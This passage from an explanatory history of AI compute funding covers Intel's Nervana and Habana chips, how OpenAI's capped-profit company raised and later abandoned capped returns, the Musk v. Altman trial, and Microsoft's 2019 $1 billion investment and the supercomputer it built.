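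This is a reason to look closely at the remedy, but not to reject the diagnosis, since Microsoft's and Nvidia's engineers measured the same problem. The NNP-T had 32 GB of fast memory, no more than the V100, so a single chip could not hold more. Its advantage was in the links between chips. Rao called connecting many chips "probably the most important problem in training", and his slides report up to 95% efficiency, against 73% for an unnamed competitor. Intel measured this on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and on BERT. At 16 bytes per parameter, ResNet-50 needs about 0.4 GB and the large version of BERT about 5 GB. Both fit easily on one chip, so the result is weak evidence of how the NNP-T would perform on models that have to be split.

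On 16 December, five weeks after the summit, Intel bought Habana Labs, an Israeli company with its own chips for training and running models. The price was approximately $2 billion (Intel, 2019), about five times the $408 million Intel had reportedly paid for Nervana. CRN's *Intel Axes Nervana AI Chips In Favor Of Habana Labs* reported that at the end of January 2020 Intel stopped developing the NNP-T and said it would supply the NNP-I only to meet existing commitments to customers. Intel said that a single design for both training and running models would let its engineers work together. The analyst Karl Freund, quoted by DCD, said Intel dropped the Nervana chips because its engineers and large customers had found them not good enough.

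WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Axes Nervana Just Two Months After Launch* found the decision puzzling on technical grounds. Habana's Gaudi training chip had the same 32 GB of memory as the NNP-T, but its ten 100-gigabit Ethernet links had little more than half the capacity of the NNP-T's links. On paper, Intel had dropped the design better suited to the problem Rao described. WikiChip Fuse suspected that Intel had chosen Habana because of software or the preferences of large customers. It named Facebook as one customer that liked Habana's chips, though a Facebook director had praised the NNP-I on stage at the November summit. In March, Rao had said of the many new chip designs then competing that "not every solution is going to win". Intel kept the Habana line and released a second Gaudi in 2022, still with Ethernet links.

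## How OpenAI's capped-profit company raised money for compute

More than two years before Rao's warning, OpenAI had concluded that it was short of hardware. It was then a nonprofit funded by donations. Its founders included Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. In early 2017 they estimated that the compute for AGI would cost "billions of dollars per year", far more than any of them expected to raise as a nonprofit, according to a post about OpenAI's dealings with Musk (OpenAI, 2024). Altman and Brockman had originally planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion, to avoid "sounding hopeless", and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. The nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

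### What OpenAI thought AGI would cost

Sutskever explained the reasoning in emails to Musk and Brockman in June and July 2017, which OpenAI (2024) later published in a timeline of the dispute. Extra GPUs had previously let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, which he thought mattered little because 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Now, he wrote, engineers could join hundreds of GPUs to run one experiment a hundred times larger than a single machine could handle in the same time. He concluded that a laboratory needed 10 to 100 times as many chips as before to stay competitive.

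Sutskever also thought that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. Researchers lost track of what they were testing if a run took longer, and they used a bigger model if it took less time. Since the length of a training run was roughly fixed, using ten times the FLOP required ten times as many chips, or chips ten times faster. He compared AI to particle physics, where cleverness can't make up for an accelerator that is too small.

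OpenAI had 600 GPUs. Sutskever estimated that Google's main AI laboratory had about 100,000 and Facebook's 15,000 to 20,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million for equipment and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. After that, OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially every year, but he saw reason to believe that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". Spending that grew tenfold each year would go from $12 million to $10 billion, a rise of about 830-fold, in just under three years.

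Based on the ratios of hardware price to training cost that Cottier and colleagues found, $10 billion of hardware would support training runs costing $100 million to $1 billion each. Pesenti said in 2019 that nobody could afford nine- or ten-figure runs.

The emails are good evidence of what OpenAI believed, but their forecast was poor. Sutskever expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years and AI hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, which is 10,000-fold over four years. On the faster of Carey's two price trends, a dollar buys only ten times as much computing after four years. If chips improve more slowly than Sutskever forecast, the same compute costs far more, so $10 billion was probably much too low. Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, testified in 2026 that the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, according to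 Cyprus Mail.

The immediate need was much smaller. In notes from November 2017, included in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman wrote that OpenAI could need at most $150 million for 2018, and that more money would not make it move faster at that point. Even this was more than the nonprofit could raise. Its donations totaled $130.5 million, according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees.

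### The ways the founders tried to pay for it

In July 2017, Brockman suggested that OpenAI stay a research nonprofit until the end of the year, then become a for-profit company working on research and hardware, and eventually a government project. The founders also considered merging with Cerebras, a startup designing AI chips. Sutskever thought that exclusive access to its chips would put OpenAI far ahead, if the designs were real. By September, though, he and Brockman expected that any purchase would go through Tesla, and they worried that Tesla's duty to its shareholders conflicted with OpenAI's mission.

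Musk agreed that a nonprofit might no longer be the right form. On 15 September 2017, his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The talks then broke down over who would control it. Musk wanted to be chief executive and own more than half the shares. He proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and the other founders would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to perhaps sixteen people and his share of the votes fell to a quarter.

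Sutskever and Brockman did not believe that Musk would give up control once the company was close to AGI. His own rules gave them reason for doubt, because adding a director would require the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so his four appointees could have blocked the appointments meant to dilute their power. When Sutskever and Brockman raised their concerns, Musk replied that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

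He then proposed that OpenAI join Tesla, which would have given it a budget of $1 billion immediately, growing exponentially after that. Musk endorsed using Tesla as OpenAI's "cash cow". But OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla, and Brockman noted that he and Sutskever would rather OpenAI stay a nonprofit.

That left OpenAI looking for bigger donations. According to Brockman's notes, Musk called this hopeless and said that when donors saw the $10 billion figure, "they're going to run to the hills". He said he had tried hard to win over Bill Gates, who never even visited the office, and had not expected to provide 70% of the cash himself.

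In January 2018, OpenAI considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, the sale of a new digital currency to the public. According to OpenAI, Musk agreed to this in mid-January but had changed his mind by the end of the month. By then he was writing that the sale would cause "a massive loss of credibility", and the others had also lost interest in the idea.

Brockman reported at the end of January that wealthy people were willing to donate but had a "very large appetite" for investing. Altman was already working on a way to take their money without a public sale. Musk left the board in February, saying he would work on AGI at Tesla.

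In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. Musk thought this missed the point because OpenAI was competing with Google. He put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant at 0% without a dramatic change, and wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Pesenti would soon argue, by contrast, that companies could not afford to spend much more on an experiment.

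Nearly all of this history comes from the parties to a lawsuit. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and OpenAI published the emails and notes in its defence, choosing which to print and blacking out some passages. Musk's lawyers quoted the same notes against it. In one entry, Brockman predicted that Musk would rightly accuse the others of dishonesty about wanting a for-profit company. In another, quoted in Lichtenberg's *‘He wanted to be CEO’* (2026), he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The founders may therefore have wanted a for-profit company partly for their own benefit. But both sides agree that money was short. Musk stated in his own court filing that the founders became concerned in 2017 that AGI would require more money than a nonprofit could raise in donations.

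### How the capped-profit company worked

On 11 March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that would limit investors' returns to a fixed multiple of their investment and pass the rest to a nonprofit. OpenAI expected to invest billions of dollars in the coming years in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers, and it knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise the money while still serving its mission. Sutskever wrote on Reddit that day that OpenAI could not stay at the cutting edge "without us massively increasing our compute investment", as TechCrunch reported.

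"LP" stands for limited partnership, a business in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners share in the profits without running the company. OpenAI's general partner was the original nonprofit, legally named OpenAI Inc., so the nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. The limited partners were the investors and the employees. The partnership took over most of OpenAI's staff and had around 100 employees.

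The partnership's main legal duty was to advance the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles published the year before. The Charter puts OpenAI's duty to humanity first and commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to AGI before it does. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. This warning appeared in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. In a 2022 message to Musk, Altman wrote that the structure let the board cancel all equity if safety required it.

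OpenAI also limited the influence of directors who stood to profit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold stakes in the partnership at one time, which meant at most three of its eight members. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including all decisions about payouts to investors and employees.

OpenAI agreed on a return cap with each limited partner in advance. Investors in the first round could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. In TechCrunch's example, an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

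### What an investor had to believe

Take an investor who expects OpenAI either to pay out the full hundredfold return or to fail and pay nothing. The investment breaks even when the chance of success, p, multiplied by the return equals the money put in:

p × 100 = 1, so p = 1%

This takes no account of the wait. Suppose the investor wants 20% a year and expects to wait ten years. Each dollar then has to bring back 1.2^10 ≈ 6.2 dollars on average:

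p × 100 = 6.2, so p ≈ 6%

So an investor who put the odds against OpenAI's success at fifteen to one could still have good reason to invest.

The cap was a fixed multiple, so the length of the wait mattered a great deal. For an investor who requires a return of 20% a year, a hundredfold payout after five years must have at least a 2.5% chance of success, and one after twenty years must have at least a 38% chance. After a little more than 25 years, a hundredfold return is too small even if it is certain. Such an investor had to expect large profits within a couple of decades at most.

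OpenAI said little about where those profits would come from. It planned to work only on new technology, not commercial products, and hoped to work out how to make a return "only once we've created safe AGI". An investor who took this literally was betting on AGI. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, a blog post written the day after the announcement, Irpan observed that the people who approved of the new company generally thought AGI was a serious possibility in the near term, meaning a chance of about 5% or more. This is close to the 6% in the example above.

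Irpan, an AI researcher, was mildly supportive of OpenAI's plan, though he thought AGI was much further off, with a 10% chance by 2045. He thought the plan made sense for people who believed that AGI might come soon from a lot of compute and a few new ideas. He thought many critics understood this argument but doubted that OpenAI believed it, and suspected that the talk of AGI was a cover for staying solvent. He wrote that if AGI did not come soon, the investors would lose their money and some interesting research would get done.

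### Who invested

OpenAI named two of its first investors: Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, who sat on OpenAI's board. Vinod Khosla, the venture firm's founder, told Fortune in March 2026 that he had invested $50 million at a $1 billion valuation. He called it "the largest bet I'd placed in 40 years by a factor of two" for a first investment in a company. He also sent his own investors a letter of apology, his only one in 20 years at the firm, saying he was going ahead although he realised "how foolhardy this looks".

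Khosla paid $50 million for about 5% of the company and could receive at most $5 billion in return. To receive that much, he would need OpenAI to be worth at least $100 billion, and more if it sold new stakes to later investors. Some technology companies were already worth far more, so he could have hoped for this without expecting AGI.

It is hard to infer from the size of the investment how likely Khosla thought success was. Lichtenberg reports that his reasons were more geopolitical than financial. The Chinese company Baidu was recruiting AI engineers near Google's headquarters, and Khosla wanted there to be "another AI effort in the West". Hoffman's foundation, as a charity, may also have cared about more than the return. Khosla gave his account seven years later, when the investment had become a famous success and a trial over OpenAI's conduct was about to begin. The apology letter is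 more convincing than this later account because it shows how the deal looked to a professional investor when he made it.

### Was a hundredfold cap a limit at all?

Many people thought the cap was so high that it hardly limited anything. TechCrunch wrote that some were concerned the structure was "limited" in name only, and suggested a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment would have allowed huge returns without making profits practically unlimited. It pointed out OpenAI had promised in 2015 to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Irpan thought a hundredfold return was about what an early investor in a really good startup might get, though less than the very best startups had paid.

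OpenAI defended the high multiple as "commensurate with the risks in front of us" and said that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees. Altman made the second point more extravagantly in 2020. *Not for Private Gain* quotes him as saying that a successful OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe" and that no single group of investors should own that. TechCrunch had compared this kind of reasoning to offering great terms on Martian real estate.

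The answer about risk is the better of the two. The next table repeats the earlier calculation for the lower caps that TechCrunch suggested.

| Return cap | Chance of success needed to get the money back | Chance needed for 20% a year over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10% | 62% |
| 20 times | 5% | 31% |
| 100 times | 1% | 6% |

With a cap of 10 times, an investor who wanted 20% a year would have had to think OpenAI more likely than not to succeed. Few people thought so in 2019. The calculation somewhat understates the appeal of lower caps, because a company can also succeed modestly and pay back three or five times the investment. Investors who cared about the mission might also have accepted lower returns. Still, a much lower cap would probably have driven away many of the investors OpenAI needed.

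The cap also turned out to be a more realistic limit than its critics thought. By October 2025, OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, 500 times its valuation when Khosla invested. Under the original cap, he could receive at most $5 billion, or 1% of OpenAI's new value. Unless later investors had diluted his 5% share to less than 1%, his stake was worth more than the cap allowed him to receive.

Irpan had also passed on the worry that if OpenAI could turn from a nonprofit into a capped-profit company, nothing would stop it from later raising the cap to 1,000 times. That worry proved justified. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate it would pass 1,000 times in about thirteen years. The change made the cap fairer to investors who had to wait a long time, but it weakened the original promise to the public.

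### How the cap ended

The capped-profit company raised money as OpenAI had intended. After March 2019, OpenAI could take money from outside investors. It raised a first round, then $1 billion from Microsoft in July, and by May 2026 it had raised more than $100 billion in total. But investors increasingly disliked the structure. *Not for Private Gain* cites reports that some later investors put in money only on the condition that OpenAI remove the cap.

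The letter opposed a plan that went further than that. OpenAI had proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The letter asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, to stop it. It objected that the new corporation's directors would have to consider shareholders' financial interests, and that only shareholders could sue if they thought the balance was wrong. Under the existing structure, the directors had a duty to the public, which the attorneys general could enforce. The letter added that removing the cap might move an enormous amount of wealth from humanity to shareholders.

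In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Altman told employees in the same announcement that the company would still move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock", which Fortune (2025) reported would remove the cap. He wrote that serving everyone who wanted to use AI already required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. He also argued that the capped-profit structure had made sense when it looked as if one project might dominate AGI, but no longer did now that there were many AGI companies.

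This second argument is weaker than it looks. If competition keeps OpenAI's profits down, few investors will reach the cap, and removing it will benefit them little. Investors who insisted on removing it presumably thought they might reach it, though they may also have wanted ordinary shares because these are easier to value and sell. Their demands therefore suggest that the cap was starting to make it harder to raise money, but do not prove that they expected enormous profits. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reported that the Japanese investor SoftBank could have cut its planned $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured.

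OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all owners now hold the same kind of ordinary stock, which rises in value with the company, without a cap. The Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can replace them at any time. It received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft holds 27%, which Fortune (2025) valued at around $135 billion. Employees, former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%.

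Under the old rules, once an investor had reached the cap, the nonprofit would have received every further dollar from that investor's stake. The Foundation gave up that claim in return for a large immediate stake of its own, which gains about 26 cents for each dollar the company's value rises, however high it goes. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's board chair Bret Taylor (2025) described the benefit of this exchange as a path to major resources "before AGI arrives". He announced that the Foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society against the risks of AI.

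A further provision partly compensates the Foundation. If the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, or about 17% a year, the Foundation will receive additional shares, and more of them the further the price rises. OpenAI describes this extra stake as significant but does not give its size, so outsiders can't tell how much of the old claim it replaces. The new arrangement is probably much better for investors if OpenAI becomes more valuable than any company in history, which is the case where the original cap mattered most.

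### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from nonprofit to for-profit went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He had dropped 24 of his 26 claims just before it began. In the remaining two, he alleged that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donations for the purpose donors intended, and had unjustly enriched themselves. Musk had donated about $38 million. He sought up to $150 billion in damages, all for the nonprofit, and asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts.

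Brockman testified that in 2017 Musk had supported a for-profit company but wanted full control of it, partly to help him raise $80 billion for a city on Mars. He also testified that his own stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations, and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, as The Decoder (2026) reported.

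On 18 May, the nine jurors decided unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. They took less than two hours, according to Michigan Public (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had helped OpenAI to break the trust. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes her as saying that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

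The jurors answered only the questions about timing, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its donors when it created the capped-profit company. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the decision would set a precedent "to loot charities" if it stood, the Washington Examiner reported in *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when his time to sue ran out was a question of fact, and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. The appeals court had not ruled by early December 2026.

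## What Microsoft bought with its $1 billion

Musk's lawsuit also named Microsoft as a defendant, so the court exhibits include years of emails in which Microsoft's executives argued about whether to spend money on OpenAI. In 2017 and 2018, most of them thought OpenAI wasn't worth the money.

### A cheap deal, then a refusal

Microsoft first won OpenAI as a customer from Amazon. Amazon had supplied $50 million of cloud computing for $10 million, according to exhibits examined by GeekWire, a technology news site. In 2016 Microsoft offered $60 million of services on Azure, its cloud platform, for the same $10 million. OpenAI paid 24 cents an hour for GPUs with a list price of $1.15, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*.

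Microsoft expected to lose $15 million on this deal over three years. If it took in $10 million, the computing must have cost it about $25 million to supply, or 42% of the list price. In exchange, it hoped for publicity, including what its planners called a "halo effect" for Azure's new GPU service. OpenAI was soon on course to use up the computing in half the planned time.

In June 2017 Musk asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs. OpenAI wanted to beat the best human players at Dota 2, a five-on-five video game. Its program won a match that August. Nadella sent his congratulations, and Altman then asked for computing worth about $300 million at list prices. He wrote that OpenAI could pay for some of it, "but not that much".

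Jason Zander, who ran Azure, calculated that Microsoft would lose about $150 million, which he told Nadella "frankly makes it a non-starter". Windows Central reports that he thought the deal would have to bring in at least $500 million of extra revenue that Microsoft could not get more efficiently another way to justify the loss. Altman then suggested a partnership with Xbox, Microsoft's games business, and offered to share OpenAI's technology. The Xbox team liked the idea but would not cover the $35 million to $50 million of Azure credits that OpenAI wanted in return.

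The executives were still arguing in January 2018. Nadella complained that Microsoft was only renting out discounted hardware and learning nothing from OpenAI's research. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote that OpenAI was treating Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" and that he was highly sceptical that a breakthrough in AGI was imminent. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had seen no sign of one when he visited OpenAI a year earlier. But they worried about losing OpenAI to Amazon if they refused. In an email printed by Sherwood News in *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026), Zander wrote that his worst case was OpenAI moving to Amazon's cloud and then producing "some big new innovation" that a competitor would share.

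Microsoft let OpenAI go anyway, and OpenAI took the Dota project to Google. The decision was reasonable given the terms. Microsoft would have sold computing below cost to a nonprofit in which it could not own a stake. Altman had offered access to OpenAI's technology in return, but Scott was not sure what Microsoft would get out of spending more.

### Six months to copy a $7,000 model

Scott testified in 2026 that Altman told him over dinner later in 2018 that OpenAI was raising $500 million through a new capped-profit company. He also learned that Reid Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board, was investing. Scott called the structure "surprising and interesting", according to GeekWire. Microsoft still had months of technical, financial and legal checks to do.

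Scott explained his reasons for going ahead in *Thoughts on OpenAI*, an email he sent to Nadella and Bill Gates on 12 June 2019 that later became a court exhibit (Nadella and Scott, 2019). He admitted that he had been wrong to dismiss OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they were competing over game-playing "stunts". The laboratories had since applied the infrastructure behind their game-playing programs to language, and Microsoft could not easily reproduce the results. Scott wrote that he "got very, very worried" when he looked into the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models.

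Scott's example was BERT-Large, Google's language model with 340 million parameters. Google had published the design, but Microsoft took about six months to train a copy because its infrastructure was not good enough. Google had already had the model for at least six months when Microsoft started, so Google had a year to build BERT into its products and move on to larger models. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had just risen by ten percentage points, which Scott attributed to models like BERT. He thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

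That same month, Synced estimated that the computing for one training run of BERT-Large cost about $7,000. Microsoft had more than $100 billion in cash, as Fortune (2019) noted when the investment became public, so money for the run cannot have been the obstacle. Microsoft lacked a system built for such work, and Scott added that its core deep learning teams were very small, had limited ambitions, and would need time to learn even with more resources.

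Scott's worry did not depend on any forecast about compute, because Microsoft would have been unable to quickly do what Google had done the year before even if compute growth had stopped in June 2019. Pesenti could have agreed with everything Scott wrote about BERT and still believed that companies would soon reach the limit of what they could afford to spend on one experiment.

*A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) credits the exchange with starting Microsoft's investment in AI. Nadella's reply suggests that he had already made up his mind. He forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, saying it was a good explanation of "why I want us to do this" and of why Microsoft would then make sure its infrastructure staff delivered.

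Scott and Hood asked the board for the $1 billion that month. Scott wrote that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results, and that gaps in experience and talent would make its own programme slow and risky. He also wanted a "frontier AI workload" for Azure, meaning a customer with demands so extreme that Microsoft would learn from them what to build. Google had such customers in its own laboratories. In 2018 Scott had objected to a customer that only wanted GPUs, but by 2019 he thought the right customer could teach Microsoft how to connect and run them.

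Gates disagreed and, according to Nadella's deposition, wanted Microsoft "to just do our own". Microsoft's later work gives his view some support. By early 2020, the company had trained a language model with 17 billion parameters, fifty times the size of BERT-Large and the largest that anyone had made public. But the partnership was several months old by then, so the model does not show how quickly Microsoft would have caught up alone.

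Nadella said in his deposition that Microsoft also invested because he and Scott had concluded that OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than other approaches. This reason was closer to OpenAI's own beliefs, since it concerned where research was heading. But Nadella gave it after that judgment had proved right, whereas Scott's email shows what Microsoft's leaders were telling one another before the deal.

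### The terms

Microsoft (2019) announced the investment on 22 July. OpenAI would move its services to Azure, the companies would build supercomputers together, and Microsoft would be OpenAI's "preferred partner" for turning its technology into products. OpenAI (2019) said Microsoft would also be its exclusive cloud provider. It planned to license some of its technology to pay for compute because building a product, the obvious option, would mean changing its focus.

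The contracts gave Microsoft more than the announcements suggested, including an option to invest another $1 billion. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that under the 2019 agreements Microsoft alone was responsible for commercialising new technology from the partnership. Microsoft could also appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but never did.

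Major decisions, such as a merger or a change of structure, needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the capital. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so no such decision could pass without its consent. If $1 billion was 85% of the total, the other partners together had contributed only about $180 million. Yet *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) reports that Brockman described Microsoft's stake as "significant but not majority". Both can be true because a partner's share of the capital need not match its share of the profits, and OpenAI's employees also held stakes.

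Microsoft's rights covered only technology OpenAI developed before AGI. If OpenAI built AGI, it would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI could also refuse to license any particular technology. Kahn (2020) observed in *Inside big tech's quest for human-level A.I* that this made some people wonder whether the investment was really about AGI.

Microsoft was not part of the first round of investors, whose returns were capped at 100 times their investment, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI would disclose Microsoft's cap. Hood told colleagues on 14 July that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and so was neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected the larger gains to come from Azure, because a successful OpenAI would need enormous amounts of computing and the cap did not limit what Microsoft could earn by selling it.

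### Cash that comes back

*OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) reports that Altman said at an event in October 2019 that Microsoft's investment was "cash" and not Azure credits. But Brockman said at the same event that OpenAI would run its AI projects exclusively on Azure. *Microsoft invests $1bn in effort to replicate human brain*, a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, had pointed out in July that much of the money would go back to Microsoft as fees, since OpenAI wanted it mainly for compute.

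The net cost of such an investment to Microsoft is:

net cost = money invested − fees paid back + cost of supplying the computing

Suppose OpenAI spends $600 million of the $1 billion on Azure, and the computing costs Microsoft 42% of the list price, as in the 2016 deal. How much of the $600 million Microsoft has left after that cost depends on the discount it gives OpenAI.

| Price OpenAI pays | Fees paid back | Cost of the computing | Net cost to Microsoft |
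|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $600 million | $250 million | $650 million |
| Half the list price | $600 million | $500 million | $900 million |
| One-sixth of the list price, as in 2016 | $600 million | $1,500 million | $1,900 million |

At the list price, Microsoft risks $650 million for a stake that would cost any other investor $1 billion. If its return were capped at ten times its investment, Microsoft would need a 6.5% chance of the full payout to break even on average, compared with 10% for an investor without a cloud business. At the 2016 price, the same stake would cost Microsoft nearly twice as much, because OpenAI would get far more computing for each dollar. The companies have not published the price they agreed in 2019.

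Altman's account conflicts with later reporting. The Information's *Free Rent*, based on internal data, reports that the deal included "a lot of Azure credits", that OpenAI could train its models practically for free, and that it had barely produced any revenue for Azure. Whether Microsoft paid in cash or credits makes little difference to its cost. If it had given OpenAI $400 million in cash and $600 million in credits at list prices, it would again have spent $650 million, since the computing would have cost it $250 million to provide. Cash would have given OpenAI more freedom, since it could also be used to pay researchers, and would have let Microsoft record the fees as sales.

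Arrangements like this later became common. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. It found that the contracts gave developers discounts and required them to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud, which it called "circular spending". The staff thought cloud companies might use this requirement to limit their possible losses.

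The saving shrinks further if chips are scarce. Lending out an idle GPU costs Microsoft little more than electricity, but if another customer would have rented it at full price, Microsoft loses that customer's fee. Circular spending therefore protects an investor best when it has computing capacity to spare, but Microsoft would have to build most of what OpenAI needed.

### How fast OpenAI meant to spend it

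Brockman said in 2019 that OpenAI would spend the money "within five years, and possibly much faster", and that the greatest benefits would go to whoever had the biggest computer. Spread evenly over five years, $1 billion is $200 million a year, more than the nonprofit had ever raised in total donations.

OpenAI did not intend to spend the $1 billion evenly. If it had spent $50 million in the first year and tripled its spending every year, it would have used $650 million after three years and run out early in the fourth. If spending had grown tenfold a year, the money would have lasted only a little over two years. With exponential growth in spending, OpenAI would soon have needed another investor, and a larger initial investment would not have delayed this for long.

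Brockman also told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted to find out whether it could reach AGI by training a network about as large as a human brain, and that he thought it was about five orders of magnitude away from building one. The newspaper took this to mean a computer 100,000 times more powerful than those of 2019. At tenfold growth a year, compute would increase that much in five years. On Carey's two price trends, computing would become between 2.6 and 18 times cheaper over the same period, so a run 100,000 times larger than one that cost $1 million in 2019 would cost between $5.6 billion and $38 billion.

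Microsoft's $1 billion would not cover such a run. Altman acknowledged this at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in October, when he said OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably". For comparison, Vanian cites United Way, a charity that raises $4.6 billion a year. OpenAI's leaders seem to have seen the Microsoft money as a way to reach the next stage, when larger models might or might not persuade someone to fund the stage after that.

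### What the critics said

Ben Recht, who studied machine learning at the University of California, Berkeley, called OpenAI a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project" in July 2019. He was also puzzled that Microsoft would need it, because the company already had one of the most respected private research institutions in the world. The reason is in Scott's email, which was not yet public. Microsoft had very good researchers, but it had not built the machinery to train large models or assigned many people to that work.

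Other critics attacked the idea that larger networks would lead to AGI. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, expected that any group with a single view of how thinking works would fail. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who ran a robotics startup, saw no evidence that larger networks would suddenly acquire common sense. He said that to expect it was "to ascribe to deep learning the quality of magic". Recht asked whether OpenAI had never heard of diminishing returns.

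Recht's remark is a claim about value, and of the three it bears most directly on spending. But even with diminishing returns, a larger run may be worth its price. A modest improvement in search or Word could be worth a great deal to Microsoft, which could sell it to a huge number of existing customers.

Even if Hammond and Marcus were right about AGI, the investment was not necessarily a mistake. Microsoft had no rights to AGI anyway, and it stood to gain from whatever OpenAI developed along the way. Kahn (2020) used Google as an example of what those gains might be. Jeff Dean told him that Google Brain's research had improved Google's search engine, translation service, maps and cloud. The investment also benefited Microsoft's reputation, which a Gartner analyst thought would help it sell cloud services and recruit engineers.

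Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University accused OpenAI of "aggressive press manipulation" to raise money, a charge OpenAI denied. Publicity probably helped OpenAI attract attention and staff. It is less likely to have fooled Microsoft, whose executives had privately doubted the talk of AGI for two years and asked for the investment mainly because of Google.

### The machine

Microsoft and OpenAI had their first supercomputer working within six months of the deal, and OpenAI used it to train the language model GPT-3. Microsoft announced the machine, which it had built exclusively for OpenAI, at its Build conference in May 2020. It was a single system with more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 GPUs. OpenAI had 600 GPUs in 2017, when Sutskever was asking for 5,000.

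Microsoft said the machine would rank among the world's five fastest publicly known supercomputers, but refused to give its speed or name its chips. *Microsoft claims it has spun up a top-five AI supercomputer* (2020), published by The Register, cites industry sources who said the GPUs were Nvidia V100s. The ranking is only a rough guide to how fast the machine could train a model. The official list ranks computers by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need, but developers mostly train neural networks with less precise numbers, which chips can process much faster.

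The roughly 38 trillion operations per second that Microsoft's ZeRO team got from each V100 in 2020 give a better basis for an estimate. If all 10,000 GPUs had worked as efficiently:

10,000 × 38 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^17 operations per second

AlphaGo Zero, the largest project on OpenAI's 2018 chart, used about 2 × 10^23 operations. OpenAI's new machine could have performed that many in about six days, close to the seven to ten days that Sutskever considered the right length for an experiment.

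Each GPU server had a network link of 400 gigabits per second. If a server held eight GPUs, each GPU's share was 50 gigabits per second, half the speed of the slow link in the earlier comparison for splitting a model across chips. Buying more GPUs had not removed the problem Rao described in November 2019.

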